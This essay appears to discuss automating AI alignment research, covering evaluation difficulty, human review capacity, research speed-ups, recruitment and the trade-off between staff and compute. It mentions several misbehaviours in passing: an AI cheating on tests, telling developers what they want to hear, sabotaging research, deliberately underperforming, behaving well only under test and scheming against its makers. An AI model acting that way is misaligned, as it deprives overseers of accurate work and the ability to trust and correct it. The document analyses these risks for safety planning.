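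He aimed to build an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Following the researcher Jan Leike, he called this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". Such a system should be no harder to make safe than a superintelligence, so if people could make a superintelligence safe on their own, they could also build an alignment MVP first and use it to help. He thought this would probably be faster, and it might work even if people could never have made a superintelligence safe by themselves.

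Developers building an automated researcher need some way to tell good research from bad, both to train the system and to know when to trust it. Without one, they may get an AI that tells them what they want to hear, cheats on its tests, or produces work that nobody knows how to assess.

Carlsmith distinguished three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

- In some research a number goes up or down, such as a model's error in predicting text. Much capabilities research is like this, and so is some safety research, such as reducing how often a model cheats.
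- Ordinary empirical science has no single number, but scientists can run another experiment or test a prediction. He put a lot of alignment research here and thought people had a good record of judging such work.
- Conceptual research has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle it, so people can only think and argue. In alignment, this includes describing how AI might become dangerous, setting an overall strategy, and making the case that a particular system is safe.

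He was most worried about conceptual work, because philosophers and political thinkers often disagree for centuries. Alignment researchers disagree too, so it is unclear whose opinion should decide whether an AI has reached the level of a top expert. But he acknowledged that conceptual work might be easier to automate, since it needs no laboratory and the best models of the time were already fairly good at philosophy.

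He proposed automating empirical research first. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways of checking AI's work, and people could apply the best methods to conceptual questions. He was cautiously optimistic that getting this far would not require major conceptual advances. The plan becomes more dangerous if the AI is secretly seeking power, because it might sabotage the research or deliberately underperform.

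Carlsmith listed a shortage of examples and of experts who can give feedback among the reasons automation might fail. He was not writing about recruitment, but a field with more good researchers would have more examples and more such experts, so people recruited before automation could be valuable partly for teaching the systems that replace them. This favours a smaller number of strong researchers over a large intake of beginners, because the benefit comes from people whose judgement is worth copying.

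In one of his examples, he doubted that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the job split into small pieces and AIs explaining the issues. If safety research is similar, ten mediocre reviewers can't replace one good one. The field would also want reviewers from several schools of thought, because a group that shares an assumption will approve of an AI that shares it.

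### More work than anyone can read

Even if human reviewers are good, there may be too few of them to read everything automated researchers write. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimated that 10,000 automated researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of that.

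Recruiting more readers would hardly help, because even 10,000 of them could read only a thousandth of the output. Lermen expects the gap to grow a hundredfold in four years as computing power increases. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since nobody reads every draft a human colleague throws away either. But the checking in the earlier table still can't consist of people reading everything. Most of it would have to be automatic, with people deciding what to sample and whether to trust the automatic checks.

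Lermen doubts that this will work. Building a trustworthy automatic checker is itself an unsolved alignment problem, and people who watch a competent machine tend to stop paying attention. Carlsmith was more hopeful because he thought automated experiments could improve the checkers step by step. On either view, people who design and test these checks are worth far more than people who just do more of the reading.

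### Which research speeds up first

If AI speeds up capabilities research before safety research, human safety researchers will for a time have to keep up with much faster capabilities research. Lermen thinks this order is likely because capabilities researchers have clear scores to aim at. The best models' scores on one widely used test of fixing software problems rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty and a lack of interest in power are much harder to define, let alone score, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

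A forecast on the EA Forum reached a similar conclusion by scoring five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors that affect how much AI could speed it up, and combined these ratings with those of three AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Among the safety areas, tests for dangerous abilities and work on controlling untrustworthy AI scored highest, and alignment theory scored lowest of all ten areas.

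The forecaster gave the quality of feedback a heavy weight, and this factor contributed most to capabilities research's lead, with an average score of 7.5 against 3.4 for safety research. Safety research scored higher on whether extra labour would help, with 8.1 against 4.5, because it depends less on computing power. If safety research is limited more by labour than by computing power, new recruits will achieve more than Greenblatt's formula for software progress implies.

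The scores came from about a week's work and depend on weights the forecaster was unsure of. One commenter thought the order might be reversed because of how long tasks take. AI may soon do anything that takes a person a week but fail at projects that take months. Testing whether a new model is better at week-long tasks would then take a long time and slow capabilities research, while many safety questions would still fit into short experiments. The commenter also thought the first AIs able to do this work might well not be scheming against their makers. The forecaster replied that scheming made little difference to the result, which depended mostly on feedback.

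The forecaster imagined a world in which AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but doesn't speed up safety research until 2032. In those two years, capabilities would advance as far as they would have in 20 years at the old speed, while safety would make only two years of progress. Safety would need ten times as many people to keep up, even if they could divide the work perfectly. No recruitment plan could supply them in time, but each safety researcher already trained would be unusually valuable. If safety research sped up first, human researchers would lose their importance sooner, but the world would be much less dangerous. The case for recruiting as insurance is therefore strongest in the areas AI will speed up last.

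### Which people to recruit, and when

In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said he thought AI was increasingly replacing or supplementing one kind of researcher that MATS trains, the "iterators" who run and refine experiments, and that mentors might start to care more about knowledge of AI safety strategy again. He also saw growing demand for another kind, "amplifiers", who make other researchers more productive, usually by managing them. "Connectors", who link theory to experiments, might also become more useful, because AI agents could test more of their ideas.

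Habryka didn't think these types were real or captured the differences that mattered. Evidence from 2026 partly supports him, since OpenAI's agents were about three times as successful at watching training runs as at writing code to serve models, and an iterator might do both. Kidd's prediction holds up best for people who choose problems and manage others, because OpenAI's agents did little planning and Fable 5 was poor at comparing proposals.

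If the field recruited fewer people to run experiments, it might later run short of people to direct them. Most senior researchers learned to judge experiments by doing many of their own. A programme could have beginners direct AI agents from the start, but nobody yet knows whether that teaches the same judgement.

One interpretability researcher worried that AI might soon do much of their work far more quickly, and that the field might not need the work before then. They thought it could be better to work on methods for using the first such systems safely, or on ideas that AI could build on later. For example, people might work out what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour and leave AI to find the explanations. But they said such ideas are hard to develop without doing some experiments, and they did not trust their own forecasts of what AI would automate. These arguments favour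 recruiting a somewhat different mix of people without giving up on any group.

Training programmes' plans for 2026 showed little shift, since Kairos and Constellation still expected fellowships to train several times as many researchers as people for other roles.

Human effort on safety at OpenAI rose while the agents were improving. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in working weeks, increased by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Through transfers, a company can quickly enlarge its safety staff with people who already know how to use its tools. It is unclear from these figures whether better agents made the company want more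 safety staff or whether the incident alone did.

### People or computing power

A safety organisation with a fixed budget has to choose between more staff and more AI for the staff it has. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, three times the cost of a $200,000 employee. An organisation with $20 million could pay for 100 people without agents or 25 with them. Each of the 25 would have to become four times as productive to match the 100, but answers from OpenAI's researchers imply that agents make them only 1.3 to 1.7 times as productive.

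Agents may still be worth using at safety organisations. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its median researcher had used only a little over $600 a day in mid-August. Spending less may provide much of the benefit. An organisation that spent $100 a day on each person, or $25,000 a year, would break even if agents made its staff 12.5% more productive.

Experiments need computing power as well. If Greenblatt's formula held for safety research and prices were fixed, an organisation would get the most from its budget by spending 55% on labour and 45% on computing. One that studies theory would need much less computing, and one that trains large models would need more. Money set aside for computers can also move between projects faster than people can. OpenAI says that when it restricted work on its Astra models in August, experiments on other models used about 85% of the computing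 power this freed. But this helps safety only if managers give the spare computing power to safety researchers.

### When another researcher would add nothing

Recruits would still be useful in research after AI matched the best experts if they could find problems the AI's own checks had missed. Carlsmith reserved the term "hand-off" for a later point, when people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that automated alignment research is safe or good. Until then, people might let the AI carry on working and step in only when they find a problem.

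How long it will last is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation of METR's results leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised that METR had seen no bottleneck to further acceleration, though shortages of computing power or limits on what people can check might still appear. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

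Someone who began two years of training in December 2026 would still have nine months left in March 2028. If OpenAI met its target, AI would by then be doing many of the experiments that person was learning to run. A course that also taught newcomers to find mistakes in research done by AI would prepare them for a job that was more likely to exist when they finished.

Recruits outside research face less competition from automated researchers. Carlsmith thought that holding back the development of more capable AI would remain extremely important even after alignment research was automated, because the automated researchers would still need time. Companies and governments would have to decide to provide that time, so people who can persuade them may remain valuable even after AI can design better experiments than any human.
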